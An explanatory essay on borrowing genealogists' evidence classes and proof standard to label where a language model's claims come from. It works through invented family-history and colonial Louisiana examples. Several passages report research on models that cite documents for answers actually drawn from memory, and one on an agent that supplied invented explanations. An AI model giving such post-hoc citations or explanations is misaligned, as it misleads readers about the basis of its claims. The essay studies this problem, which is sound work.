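# Genealogical evidence grading as a model for provenance labels on AI claims

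## What a provenance label on a model's claim is

A provenance label is a tag on a single claim that shows where the claim came from, much as a footnote does in scholarly prose. These labels matter for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the models mix material of very different origin in one paragraph, all in the same tone. Professional genealogists routinely sort claims about the dead by origin, using an unusually fine-grained vocabulary. A model could in principle label each of its claims with terms based on that vocabulary. It is still quite unclear whether this would make its answers more reliable or only more convincing.

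An invented case shows the difficulty. A user who is tracing a great-grandmother gives a model two documents. One is a marriage certificate for Anna Keller and Thomas Reid, dated Hull, 4 June 1887. The other is a burial register with an entry for Anna Reid, widow of Thomas, buried on 12 March 1921 at the age of 58. The user asks for a summary, and the model writes:

> Anna Keller married Thomas Reid in Hull on 4 June 1887. She was 24 or 25 at the time. Hull was then a busy port for emigrants travelling from northern Europe to America.

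The model copied the wedding details from the certificate. Anna's age at marriage appears in neither document, so the model calculated from the burial entry that she was born in 1862 or 1863, then used that to work out her age at the wedding. The remark about Hull came only from what the model had learned in training.

All three sentences have the same grammar and sound equally certain. The reader can't tell from them that any mistake in the burial register would carry over to Anna's age, or that no document supports the sentence about Hull. Labelling the sentences "copied from the certificate", "inferred from the certificate and the register", and "from memory" would make this clear and help a reader with limited time decide what to check first.

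### Claims, labels and grades

A claim is smaller than an answer and often smaller than a sentence. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) starts from the "standalone proposition", a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only when it was uttered. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader cannot tell who "he" is, but it passes once it names George Harrison and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music*. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) divides sentences further. It counts two claims in a sentence about the heart pumping blood and regulating the oxygen supply, because one half could be true and the other false.

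The size of the unit matters in practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes a case from commercial use in which an AI agent delivered accurate tables of numbers with invented explanations. One score for the whole answer would have hidden the invented explanations, though a single incident doesn't show how common this fault is.

Unlike a provenance label, an evidence grade also ranks or classifies how well the evidence supports the claim. "From memory" is a provenance label, while "Weak: from memory, no document found" is an evidence grade, which can be wrong in more ways. Some labels lie in between. In *GenProve*, for instance, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mark whether each sentence quotes its source, compresses it or draws an inference from it.

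Attribution means linking a model's statement to a document that supports it. Under Rashkin and colleagues' test, a document supports a claim if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to this document, [claim]." The test allows for inference, so a passage with Harrison's birth date and the album's release date supports the claim that he was 25 when it was released, even though the passage doesn't state his age.

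Model memory is whatever a model can state from training alone, with no document supplied. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classic test in which researchers give a model a sentence with the last word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___", and check how highly the model ranks the right word.

Confabulation is the hardest of these terms to define because people use it in different senses. In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, applied it to "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model given identical instructions may name the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. The paper's definition excludes errors that a model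 makes consistently because its training data contained them.

For judging labels, it is more useful to say that a model confabulates when it states as fact something it has no basis for. Accurately copying a mistaken register is then not confabulation. But if the model had added that the Reids had four children, with nothing about the family in the documents or its training, that would be confabulation even if they did have four. The remark about Hull also came from memory, but it had a basis. A reader who sees only the text cannot tell these two claims apart, which is a problem for any scheme that labels both "from memory".

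### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually score attribution with two fractions. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined them for answers that carry citations in the text:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements about the outside world

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

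A citation that supports only part of a statement counts toward precision when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. The answer about Anna, with the sentence about children and some citations added, is a worked example.

| Sentence | Citation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Keller married Thomas Reid in Hull on 4 June 1887. | certificate | full |
| | register | partial (she was Thomas's widow) |
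| She was 24 or 25 at the time. | certificate | partial (date of the wedding) |
| | register | partial (age at burial) |
| Hull was then a busy port for emigrants. | certificate | none |
| The couple had four children. | none | |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. The certificate counts for the wedding, and both documents count for Anna's age because both are needed to work it out. The register does not count for the wedding because the certificate supports that sentence by itself, and the certificate does not support the sentence about Hull.

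A system can game precision or recall if only one is measured. As Liu and colleagues point out, citing every page on the internet for every sentence would give high recall but very low precision. A model that cited only the certificate, and only for the wedding, would have 100% precision but only 25% recall.

Neither fraction depends on whether the register has Anna's age right, or on whether the model used the certificate when it wrote about the wedding. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave out the source's accuracy. They treat the document as given and leave its quality to other measures.

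### Origin, support and truth

Three questions about a claim therefore need separate answers: where it came from, whether the source supports it, and whether it is true.

Suppose the neighbour who reported Anna's death guessed her age, and she was actually 61. The sentence about her age at marriage would then be false, even though it came from the documents and they support it. The sentence about Hull is true, but it came from memory and no supplied document supports it. It is harder to spot a citation that misstates where a true, supported claim came from. For example, the model might have learned the Reids' wedding date from a family-history website during training, repeated it from memory, and then cited the certificate because it gave the same date.

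*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support a statement, from contributive sources, which helped to cause it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues draw the same distinction for citations. A correct citation supports its statement, while a faithful one also reflects real use of the document. They call a failure of faithfulness "post-rationalization".

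In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured whether models that are given a few retrieved passages, and cite them, rely on those passages or on memory. They took a fact that appeared in both an answer and the passages, usually a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that then gave the false version had relied on the passages, and one that repeated the original had relied on memory.

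By this test, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) still cited a source for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as for claims that came from the passages.

The exact rates are uncertain. Abbas and colleagues tested only small open models, and their figures depended on how far off the false date was. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the date was off by a few years and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. In a separate experiment, Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. The rates for today's largest models could lie well outside these ranges.

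The origin of a claim matters little to a reader who opens the cited document and checks that it supports the claim. Most readers do not check, and they take the citation to mean that the answer depended on the evidence. In the experiment, when the passages were changed to give a different date, some models kept the old answer and still cited passages. A citation that a model picks because it agrees with an answer already chosen adds little reason to believe the answer.

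Whether a claim is supported is also separate from whether it is true. When Fadeeva and colleagues classified the claims of a small Llama model, 91.0% were true but the retrieved text supported only 37.3%. Part of this gap arose because they had told the model to draw half of its claims from its own knowledge. Even so, a checker that treated every unsupported claim as an error would reject many true ones.

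Developers often combine all of this into one number, a confidence score. The usual test of such a score is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove true. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) compute a calibration gap by subtracting accuracy from average stated confidence. In a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez ran, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported nearly the same average confidence, 97.9% and 97.8%. The OpenAI model got 97.1% of the answers right and the Google model 84.3%, so the gaps were 0.8 and 13.5 percentage points, a difference that users could not have seen from the confidence scores alone.

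Suppose developers solved that problem and every score were perfectly calibrated. The score would still leave out what a reader needs in order to check a claim. Fadeeva and colleagues write the probability that a claim is true as a sum of two parts:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

With illustrative values, a claim that the documents very probably support gets a confidence of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80, or 80%. A claim that they very probably do not support can get the same confidence, since 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.80. For the first claim, the sensible next step is to open the document and check whether it is reliable. For the second, there is probably no supporting document to open, and the reader has to look elsewhere. The formula also treats unsupported claims as the ones that come from memory, so it cannot represent a claim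 that the model remembered and the document happens to support.

Sánchez concludes that auditors should ask for "receipts", a trail from each claim to its evidence, because the person who signs a report can check a receipt but not a feeling of confidence. So far this is only an argument, because the audit did not test whether receipts improve decisions.

### Why genealogy is a candidate

Genealogists face the same problem every day. A birth date may survive only in a typed copy of a lost register, on a death certificate with details supplied by the dead man's son-in-law, or in two records that disagree. Genealogists have separate terms for whether a record is original or derivative, whether the informant had firsthand knowledge, and whether the information answers the question directly. Evidence Explained's *QuickLesson 17*, by the genealogist Elizabeth Shown Mills, adds a check on whether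 several records go back to a common source. That check would suit a model that may have been trained on hundreds of copies of one mistake. According to the US Board for Certification of Genealogists (BCG), the field gave up the legal standard of "preponderance of the evidence" because accumulating evidence does not always amount to proof.

The fit is imperfect, though, because a model that labelled each claim for its readers would be doing something genealogists avoid. Mills says that genealogists do not "artificially peg labels onto every 'fact'" in their reports, and compares the terms to parts of speech, which a good writer understands without labelling every word. Nobody appears to have tested genealogical grades on a model's output either, so for now the case for borrowing them rests on analogy.

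### Fewer confabulations or false authority

Labels may reduce confabulation, because a model that has to name an origin for every claim may drop the claims for which it finds none, or at least mark them as coming from memory. A test could give one model the same questions with and without the labelling requirement and count baseless claims per answer and per hundred claims. The second count is needed because a model that says less will also confabulate less. The labels also need an external check, such as the altered passages that Abbas and colleagues used. If the labels are reliable, false claims should be concentrated under the weaker ones.

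The worry is that labels could create false authority, where readers believe a claim more because of its label even though the label does not track truth. NIST warns that invented citations and reasoning may lead people to trust a system when they should not. Researchers would have to test for false authority on readers, by showing the same false claim to randomly chosen groups, with and without a label, and checking whether the label raises belief. They would also need to include true claims, because a label that raises belief only in true claims is working as intended.

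Readers' stated trust is poor evidence for either side. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited text written by a model, once with ordinary source citations and once with a display that matched each claim to evidence in the papers. The detailed display lowered the researchers' stated trust in the model but did not change how heavily they relied on the model's text.

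Both expectations can also come true at once. Suppose labels cut a model's false claims from ten per hundred to six, while the share of false claims that readers believe rises from 50% to 90%. The model is then more accurate, but its readers form 5.4 false beliefs per hundred claims, up from 5.

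## How certified genealogists classify sources, informants and evidence

The terms a model might use come from a chart by Mills, the Evidence Analysis Process Map. It separates three things that people tend to conflate in everyday speech. A source is a container, such as a register or a gravestone. Information is what the source contains. Evidence is what a researcher takes the information to mean for a particular question. Each has three classes, so genealogists have nicknamed the chart the "3x3".

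| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | original record | derivative record | authored narrative |
| Information | primary | secondary | undetermined |
| Evidence | direct | indirect | negative |

Editions of the handbook *Evidence Explained* up to 2012 included a version with only two classes in each row. According to Evidence Explained, Mills expanded it to clarify points that often caused ambiguity.

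### Sources

An original record is the first recording of an event or statement, such as a baptismal entry, a sworn deposition or a photograph. A derivative record is one that someone later made from an original, such as a transcript, translation, index or database entry. An authored narrative, such as a family history, draws on many earlier sources and adds the writer's conclusions. In *Assessing Genealogical Sources*, the genealogist Thomas Jones uses newspapers to distinguish records from narratives. A death notice that only reports the facts of a death is a record, while an obituary that a journalist put together from informants and older news items is a narrative.

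Jones counts a first recording as original even if someone made it decades after the event. Midwestern Microhistory's *There Is No Such Thing as a Primary Source* (2012), a blog post by the genealogist Harold Henderson, instead requires an original to date from at or near the time of the event. A clear image of an original counts as the original. A transcript is always derivative, even if the original goes missing, as NGS Monthly's *The Great Mix-Up* points out.

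Genealogists prefer originals because each time a record is copied, someone may misread a word, mistype it or leave it out. Some sources are hard to classify, and Evidence Explained's *Source Analysis 101* (2014) describes many as lying on a "sliding scale" between original and derivative.

### Informants

Genealogists classify information by how the person who supplied it knew it. Primary information comes from someone who took part in the event or saw it, even if they described it forty years later. Secondary information comes from someone who only heard about it. Information is undetermined when nobody can tell who the informant was or how that person knew. Most census entries are undetermined because they seldom show which household member or neighbour answered the questions.

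Jones avoids the term "primary source" because it gives everything in a document the same value, and many documents mix firsthand and secondhand information. Henderson's example is a death certificate. The cause of death is primary information, normally from a doctor who examined the dead man. The birthplace of the dead man's father is secondary, since whoever supplied it was almost certainly not present at that birth. Readers who accept the whole certificate as a "primary source" will trust the birthplace too much, and they may overlook an eyewitness account in a county history if they dismiss the book as a "secondary source".

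Copying a record doesn't change who the informant was. If someone publishes an abstract of the certificate, the abstract is a derivative record, but the cause of death in it is still primary information. Taylor states this as a general rule in *Analyzing Evidence*, a handout for family historians. A genealogist therefore has to classify the source separately from the information, and classify each item of information individually.

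Deciding whether information is primary or secondary can require knowledge from outside the document. NGS Monthly describes a case in which two sisters gave depositions about the same birth. Mary Masterson testified that she and a man named Jacob had lived together for eight months and that he was the father of her child. Her account is primary information. Her sister Hattie Gerwig also named Jacob as the father, but her account is secondary because she had been too young at the time to remember the events. Since both women were family members testifying under oath, a researcher would have to work out Hattie's age to know that their accounts should be classified differently.

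### Evidence

The class of evidence depends on the question, so the same words can belong to more than one class. Evidence Explained's *QuickLesson 13* shows this with Thomas Jefferson's November 1794 list of the people he enslaved. One entry reads "Sally 73", for Sally Hemings, born in 1773. The lesson draws on a study by Helen Leary, a past president of BCG, that examined whether Hemings was the mother of Thomas Woodson, as his descendants maintain.

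The entry is direct evidence of when Hemings was born because it gives an answer outright, though direct evidence can still be incomplete or wrong. It is also indirect evidence on whether she could have been Woodson's mother. To address that question, it must be combined with other records, which put Woodson's birth around the middle of 1784, when Hemings was between ten and twelve.

The same list also provides negative evidence, which is the absence of something that should be there. Hemings had her first child in 1790. If that child had been Tom Woodson, Jefferson should have listed a boy of about four named Tom, but he did not.

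The line between direct and indirect evidence can be hard to draw. Mills says direct evidence may require a calculation or a correlation. Taylor, quoting definitions from handbooks by Mills and Jones, calls evidence indirect when two or more items suggest an answer only in combination. Anna Keller's age at her wedding seems to fit both descriptions, because it is worked out from the date on the marriage certificate and the age in the burial register.

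### The "Egyptian" settlers of Louisiana

Mills demonstrates the whole chart on a newspaper claim that sounds like folklore. On 19 April 1851, the editor of a newspaper in Alexandria, Louisiana, told readers that "Egyptians and French" had first settled the parish in about 1770. Mills asked whether any of the first settlers really were "Egyptians" and classified the documents that bore on the answer.

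| Document | Source | Information | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper item, April 1851 | original | secondary | direct |
| Deposition of Bret Lacour, May 1851 | original, or one of several originals | primary | direct |
| Published transcript of the 1773 census | derivative | undetermined | direct, perhaps |
| Baptism in New Orleans, 1755 | original | undetermined | negative (on whether the parents were married) |

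For the baptism, Mills classifies only the evidence. The other two entries in that row apply her definitions.

The newspaper item is an original record because the claim first appeared in print there. The information is at least fourth-hand, because the editor got it from the marshal who took the census, the marshal got it from some resident, and that resident almost certainly had no firsthand knowledge of a settlement in 1770. The item is direct evidence only in the sense that it answers the question.

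A month later Bret Lacour, an elderly man who had lived in the parish since "1803 or 1804", testified under oath about a land claim. He said a neighbour's wife had an Indian father and a mother named Babé, who was "what is called an Egyptian". Lacour knew these people, so his information is primary, but his firsthand knowledge covers what the neighbours called Babé, not her ancestry.

Mills does not count the deposition as support for the newspaper, because nobody knows who talked to the marshal, and it could have been Lacour.

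The 1773 census is more useful. In the published transcript, the word *Boheme* appears before the seventh of eight families. Historians of Louisiana had usually translated it as "vagabond", but it can also mean "Gypsy", and early European writers often called the Roma "Egyptians". Because the translation is uncertain, Mills marks the evidence "direct, perhaps". The post's commandant compiled the census and personally knew the families, but nobody knows who gave him details such as their ages. In the original census, he had applied the word to the last two households, and the wife in one was the daughter of the widow who headed the other.

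Mills accepts the census as independent corroboration of the two statements from 1851. The commandant's list went to the governor and then to Seville, and no copy stayed in the parish for Lacour or the marshal's informant to read. The details also match. The household included a young woman named Barbe, and Babé was the usual nickname for Barbe. In the original, a village of Apalache Indians comes right after the two families, and Lacour had placed Babé's family among the Apalache.

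This argument rules out copying, but the commandant and Lacour may both have relied on what the family told its neighbours. Dozens of other colonial records remove most of that doubt. They support the newspaper's unlikely claim by tracing Babé's grandmother to a group of Romani people whom France deported in 1720 and whom officials variously described as *bohème*, *gitano*, Gypsy and Egyptian.

A baptism raised the separate question of whether Babé's parents were married. In June 1755 a New Orleans priest recorded her as the daughter of Bernard Marsant and Cécile Christophe. He left out the word "legitimate", which appears in the neighbouring entries and which custom required for the child of a married couple. The omission suggests that they were not married, although the priest could have made a slip. In the 1773 census, the commandant called Barbe the natural daughter of Cécile, meaning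 she was born outside marriage. Eighteen years after the baptism, he was reporting what people in his settlement knew, so Mills treats the two records as independent.

Mills used indirect evidence to examine whether Thérèse Christophe was Cécile's sister, because no record states that they were related. In November 1744 Thérèse chose Marie Claire Le Clert as godmother to her son, and three months later Cécile chose Marie Claire's husband as godfather to her own baby. Thérèse's husband witnessed the wedding of Cécile's daughter. Mills lists eight such records and concludes that the links are too many for coincidence. She also reports that the two women never appear together in any record, although sisters normally would, which is evidence against the relationship. She suggests that they may have quarrelled, or that Thérèse's respectable life and Cécile's unruly one kept them apart.

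### Why independence matters

A short calculation shows how much depends on whether two reports are independent. Suppose that before seeing any document, a researcher puts the odds that a claim is true at 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. Suppose also that each report is four times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Statisticians call that figure the likelihood ratio, and they update the odds by multiplying:

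new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of each independent report

With two independent reports, the odds become 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or 4 to 1, and the probability rises to 80%. A third independent report would raise it to 94%. If one of the two reports copies the other, we multiply by 4 only once, so the odds become 1/4 × 4 = 1 and the probability is 50%. The copy adds nothing because someone could have copied the first report whether it was true or false. A hundred more copies would still leave the probability at 50%.

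Often nobody knows whether two reports share an origin, as with the newspaper item and Lacour's deposition. Suppose there is an even chance that they do, in which case the second is certain to repeat the first. Suppose also that an independent witness would make the report with a probability of 80% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The probability of a second report is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. Its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which would raise a probability of 50% to 60%. On these assumptions, Mills's refusal to count such a pair as corroboration is slightly too strict, but it is closer to right than counting both reports in full.

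A page of the handbook by Evidence Explained rejects giving pieces of information numerical values and adding them up, but it reaches the same conclusion, that a doubtful claim does not outweigh a correct one from a single excellent source, however often people repeat it. Jones (2012), in *Perils of Source Snobbery*, gives the example of a birth date copied from a family Bible onto a gravestone, which duplicates the date without corroborating it. Jones lists gravestones among original records, so a reader could not tell this from the source's class. Independence therefore needs its own check, and the contents of *Genealogy Standards*, BCG's manual, include a separate standard for it.

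### Negative evidence and finding nothing

Researchers often fail to find what they are looking for, and this usually means little. Mills calls such failures negative findings. Negative evidence requires a reason to expect the missing information in the place searched. Hoitink (2022), in *Direct, indirect, and negative evidence*, compares it to a shadow that would not exist unless the answer were there to cast it. The comparison makes negative evidence sound firmer than it is, since a priest could have left the same gap in the register by mistake.

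In the case of Babé's parents, the missing word in the baptismal record is negative evidence. Mills also found no marriage record for the couple anywhere in the colony, which she classes as a negative finding. A later fire destroyed part of the New Orleans registers, so a record of a wedding might once have existed.

Likelihood ratios can illustrate the difference, here with invented figures. Suppose priests left out "legitimate" for 5% of children whose parents were married and for all children whose parents were not. The omission is then 20 times as likely if the parents were unmarried. Now suppose half of all marriage entries have been lost. A search will always fail if the couple never married and will fail half the time if they did, so the ratio is only 2. The failed search is therefore some evidence that they never married, but much weaker evidence than the missing word.

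A failed search can become negative evidence if it covers the right records. Leary found a Virginia deed of 23 June 1807 that named Thomas Woodson as the holder of neighbouring land. She went through all the county's surviving deeds, probate files and tax rolls and found no sign that he had bought land, inherited it or paid tax on it. If he didn't own the land, he must have leased it. The law allowed only people aged 21 or over to sign a lease, so he was born before 23 June 1786, too early to be the child whom Hemings bore in 1790. One overlooked deed of sale would undo this conclusion.

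### The Genealogical Proof Standard

None of these classes amounts to proof. Leary (1998), in *Evidence Revisited*, writes that no single item can establish a statement about a specific person, however reliable or direct it is. For a conclusion to count as proved, it has to meet the Genealogical Proof Standard, whose five parts BCG sets out. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The researcher has searched as exhaustively as is reasonable.
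2. The citations are complete and accurate.
3. The researcher has analysed the evidence thoroughly and compared the items with one another.
4. The researcher has resolved any conflicts in the evidence.
5. The written conclusion is sound and rests on the strongest evidence.

Woodson's age shows what resolving a conflict involves. The censuses of 1820, 1850 and 1860 all fit a birth in about mid-1784. The 1870 census gives his age as 80, which implies a birth in 1789 or 1790 and would suit a first child of Sally Hemings. Leary distrusted the 1870 figure not simply because three censuses outnumbered one, but because the enumerator had rounded the ages in the household, listing Woodson's 32-year-old son James as 40.

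The standard replaced "preponderance" of the evidence, the test that courts use in civil cases. Leary recalls that genealogists had tried to judge their evidence by that test for at least 25 years. In the summer of 1997 the trustees of BCG voted to stop using the term. In a civil court, the evidence only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Genealogists had always required more, enough to convince a reasonable and unbiased person, though less than a criminal court requires. Some researchers had also come to treat the term as a measure of how much evidence makes a proof.

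Leary insists that the trustees dropped only the name and left the standard unchanged. BCG now describes a larger change, in which genealogists gave up a legal principle that did not suit their work. Selberg's guide for lawyers, *Evidence Standards in Genealogical Research* (2010), helps reconcile the two accounts. Selberg writes that what genealogists practised under the old name was closer to "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter legal test.

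BCG published the new standard in 2000, in *The BCG Genealogical Standards Manual*. Under the standard, whose text Selberg reproduces, a critic cannot discredit a conclusion merely by objecting that something else could have happened. Conclusions about an ancestor are also never permanent under the standard, and new evidence or a flaw in the reasoning reopens the question. A label that a model attached once and never revised would not meet the requirement to stay open to revision.

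The manual became *Genealogy Standards* in 2014. A second edition followed in 2019, with 90 standards, including seven on DNA evidence. A revised second edition came out in 2021 and appears to be current, since a copy of BCG's standards pages on Cyndi's List, a genealogy website, dates from after March 2025 and still cites it.

### Words for confidence

Genealogists grade their conclusions in words. In *Our Research Conclusions*, Mills (2025) distinguishes hypotheses, theories and proof. A hypothesis guides further research, and the researcher has to try as hard to disprove it as to prove it. A theory is a tentative conclusion that falls short of proof even after extensive research, so it needs a qualifier such as "possibly" or "likely".

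The handbook offers six of these qualifiers. The definitions below are shortened from those Mills quoted in a comment on Anglo-Celtic Connections' *Perceptions of Probability in Genealogy* (2018).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| certainly | no reasonable doubt, after sound research |
| probably | more likely than not, after sound research |
| likely | some supporting evidence, but far from proof |
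| possibly | the odds are at least slightly in favour |
| apparently | an impression, usually from common experience, that nobody has tested |
| perhaps | plausible, but still to be tested |

This list is hard to turn into a scale of probability. "Probably" and "possibly" both mean that the odds are better than even, though "possibly" is two places lower. The bottom two terms mainly indicate that nobody has done the research yet, rather than that research found weak support. Mills presents the list as one possible set and says that no universal scheme exists.

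Readers may also rank the words differently. The blog post was about a poll in which 46 Reddit users assigned probabilities to such phrases and placed "likely" above "probably", the reverse of Mills's order. A poll of that size and kind is weak evidence about readers in general, but it shows that a writer cannot assume that readers share his or her order.

Mills addresses the vagueness by requiring writers to explain their qualifiers. Evidence Explained's *Using Wiggle Words (Qualifiers)* calls an unexplained qualifier a "cop-out", because readers need to know what the conclusion is based on. An evidence grade consisting only of the word "probably" would break that rule.

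### Why the classes do not rank claims

Each row of the chart, read from left to right, is only a rough scale from strong to weak. NGS Monthly says that primary information is more likely to be accurate than secondary information, and Jones doubts that a proof with nothing from original records will convince anyone. But the newspaper item about the Egyptians was fourth-hand hearsay, even though it was both "original" and "direct". Anyone who added up its labels would have rated it above the 1773 census transcript, which turned out to be the better guide.

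Jones also lists errors that genealogists have documented in the kinds of record they trust most. One will left out the testator's eleven children and misidentified three heirs, a tax roll listed a dead man as a living taxpayer, and a family Bible contained invented entries. He argues that analysing a source shows whether it is likely to contain errors, but only comparison with other evidence can show whether a particular statement is right. He also says that most of the sources genealogists look down on, such as undocumented online family trees, are accurate, though he gives no count.

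Mills's objection to labelling every fact is consistent with this. The classes help genealogists think, and a reader who saw only the labels would miss the comparison that gives them meaning. Some family-tree programs let users attach a certainty code to a fact, but professional reports do not use such codes.

BCG's documentation standards call for a citation for every fact that is not common knowledge. A good professional report therefore lets readers trace each claim to a source, and it discusses the classes of source, informant and evidence only where they affect the argument. A model that gave an exact citation for each claim would follow genealogical practice closely, but adding "original, secondary, direct" after each citation would go beyond that practice.

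Genealogists still have to be able to classify correctly. Under BCG's (2021) scoring guidelines, an applicant for certification meets the standard for analysing a document by recognising all the direct, indirect and negative evidence in it that bears on the question. Applicants may use weak evidence in their reports, but they have to defend it.

### Whether genealogists agree

A label is more useful if different people would apply the same label to the same item. None of the standards, lessons and certification documents described here reports how often trained genealogists do so, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested this. Some disagreement seems likely because Henderson and Jones give different definitions of an original record, and Anna Keller's age at her wedding could be classified as either direct or indirect evidence.

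Certification offers the closest thing to a test of whether judges agree. Hare (2017), in *A Look at BCG's Evaluation System*, reports that about forty judges assessed some seventy portfolios a year. Three or four judges independently scored each new application against 48 guidelines. Their evaluations were never identical, and Hare expects they never will be, because judges differ in experience and strictness. If the first three disagree about whether an applicant should pass, BCG sends the portfolio to an arbitration judge.

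Hare does not say how often that happens. A judge's verdict covers a whole portfolio, so the figure would not show how often two experienced genealogists disagree over whether one line in a register is primary or secondary information.

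## Translating the genealogical classes into labels for model claims

Genealogists designed their classes for human researchers, who work from records and can defend their judgments afterwards. The classes apply to language models only by analogy, and while some need almost no change, others lose much of their meaning.

### Source

Any answer a model writes is a new source. Mills makes the same point about her own work in Evidence Explained's lesson on the "Egyptian" settlers. She created a derivative when she transcribed the newspaper item, and an authored narrative when she built it into a study. Labels therefore have to describe the source the model took a claim from. If they described the model's answer, nearly every claim would be labeled "authored narrative", and the labels would not help readers.

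On that reading, the classes suit retrieved documents quite well. A court judgment or meeting minutes would be an original record, a page summarising the judgment is a derivative record, and an encyclopedia article drawing on many such pages is an authored narrative. If the model reaches a conclusion that none of its documents states, the model's own synthesis is the authored narrative, and the label should also name the documents it drew on.

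Software often converts a web page or a scanned document to plain text before a model reads it. The plain text is closer to a transcript than to an image of the original, so a model can work from a derivative while its citation links to the original.

Claims that a model makes from memory do not fit the chart's row for sources. The chart has "undetermined" only in the row for information, because a genealogist always has a source in hand, even when nobody knows who supplied its contents. A label for models needs an extra value in the source row, such as "none identified".

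### Informant

When BCG describes a vote by its own trustees, the information is primary because the informant took part in the event. A journalist who learns of the vote from a press release supplies secondary information. Many web pages name neither an author nor a source, so their information is undetermined.

"Undetermined" is also the accurate label for a claim from memory. The model may have learned it from an eyewitness account, an encyclopedia or a joke, and its answer doesn't show which. But the label doesn't distinguish well-founded claims from poorly founded ones. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark on identifying people in sources about the Mongol world, notes that many people who matter to historians are too obscure to be well represented in training data. A model's memory of when Genghis Khan died is probably much better founded than its memory of when Anna Keller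 married.

In *Citing ChatGPT*, forum user cryptoref (2023) proposed a citation for a ChatGPT answer about the age of majority in Tennessee in 1837. The answer was well written but wrong, and ChatGPT gave a wrong source when asked for one. Mills agreed that a personal message was the best model for the citation, because the chatbot stored nothing publicly and reportedly gave different users different answers to the same question.

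In late 2025, Hawthorne asked in *AI Citation* (2025) how to cite a short biography that ChatGPT had written from facts pasted in from an online family tree. Mills kept the citation of the chat but added a full citation for the tree page that held the facts. Readers can then find the tree and judge it for themselves, which they could not do if the label were only "ChatGPT".

### Evidence

The definitions of direct and indirect evidence need no change, but they assume a stated question. A model's answer usually includes claims about things the user never asked about, like the remark about Hull, and someone would have to supply a question for each of these claims before it could count as evidence.

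A model that searches and finds nothing usually has only a negative finding, rather than negative evidence, because a search tool typically returns a small selection of pages. It can claim negative evidence if it has read a whole document in which the missing item ought to appear.

A note attached to the Association of Professional Genealogists' *APG Code of Ethics and Professional Practices* (2024) lists the rise of generative AI among the changes in the profession since the previous revision. The review committee also surveyed members and received a dozen responses. The main concerns were generative AI and the use of DNA in police investigations, according to the *APG Code of Ethics Review Committee Rationale and Process 2024* (2024). Yet none of the code's ten clauses mentions AI. Since a reader would expect such a clause, its absence suggests that the association deliberately kept the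 wording general, as does the committee's stated aim of "evergreen" principles.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks when BCG abandoned "preponderance of the evidence", and the model retrieves only Selberg's 2010 article from the *Michigan Bar Journal*. The model answers (the answer is invented, but the article is real):

The lawyer Noel C. Stevenson had urged genealogists to adopt the term. In 1997 the Board announced that it was abandoning the term, and it then had no named standard of proof until 2000.

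Selberg gives the year 1997 outright. The gap until 2000 is the model's inference from two dates, the announcement in 1997 and the publication of the Genealogical Proof Standard in 2000. Selberg also tells the story of the lawyer but calls him "Neal C. Stevenson", so the model must have taken "Noel" from memory. The three-part labels are:

| Claim | Source | Information | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
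| The Board announced the change in 1997. | authored narrative (Selberg's article) | secondary | direct |
| It had no named standard until 2000. | authored narrative (the model's inference from the article) | secondary | indirect |
| The lawyer's first name was Noel. | none identified (memory) | undetermined | direct |

The information about the Board is secondary because Selberg was a law librarian, and nothing in the article suggests that she took part in the decision. She cites no source for the year.

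The claim about 1997 is supported, since Leary reported in BCG's newsletter in January 1998 that the trustees had voted the previous summer. But the two dates in Selberg's article aren't enough to infer that the standard had no name in between. Leary suggested calling it "the genealogical proof standard" in the same newsletter piece, so the name was in print two years before the manual, though it is unclear how soon the Board officially adopted it. The label "indirect" would have been useful here because it marks the one claim that no document states.

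The name from memory, Noel, has the weakest label of the three, but it is correct. The Los Angeles Times' *All Evidence Must Be Considered*, which recommends Stevenson's book, gives the same name. A model that followed the common instruction to prefer supplied documents to memory would have copied the mistake. Selberg's article makes a similar mistake in a footnote, which credits the text of the standard published in 2000 to a 1979 book by Stevenson. The label "authored narrative" is a fair warning of such errors, but it doesn't show where they are.

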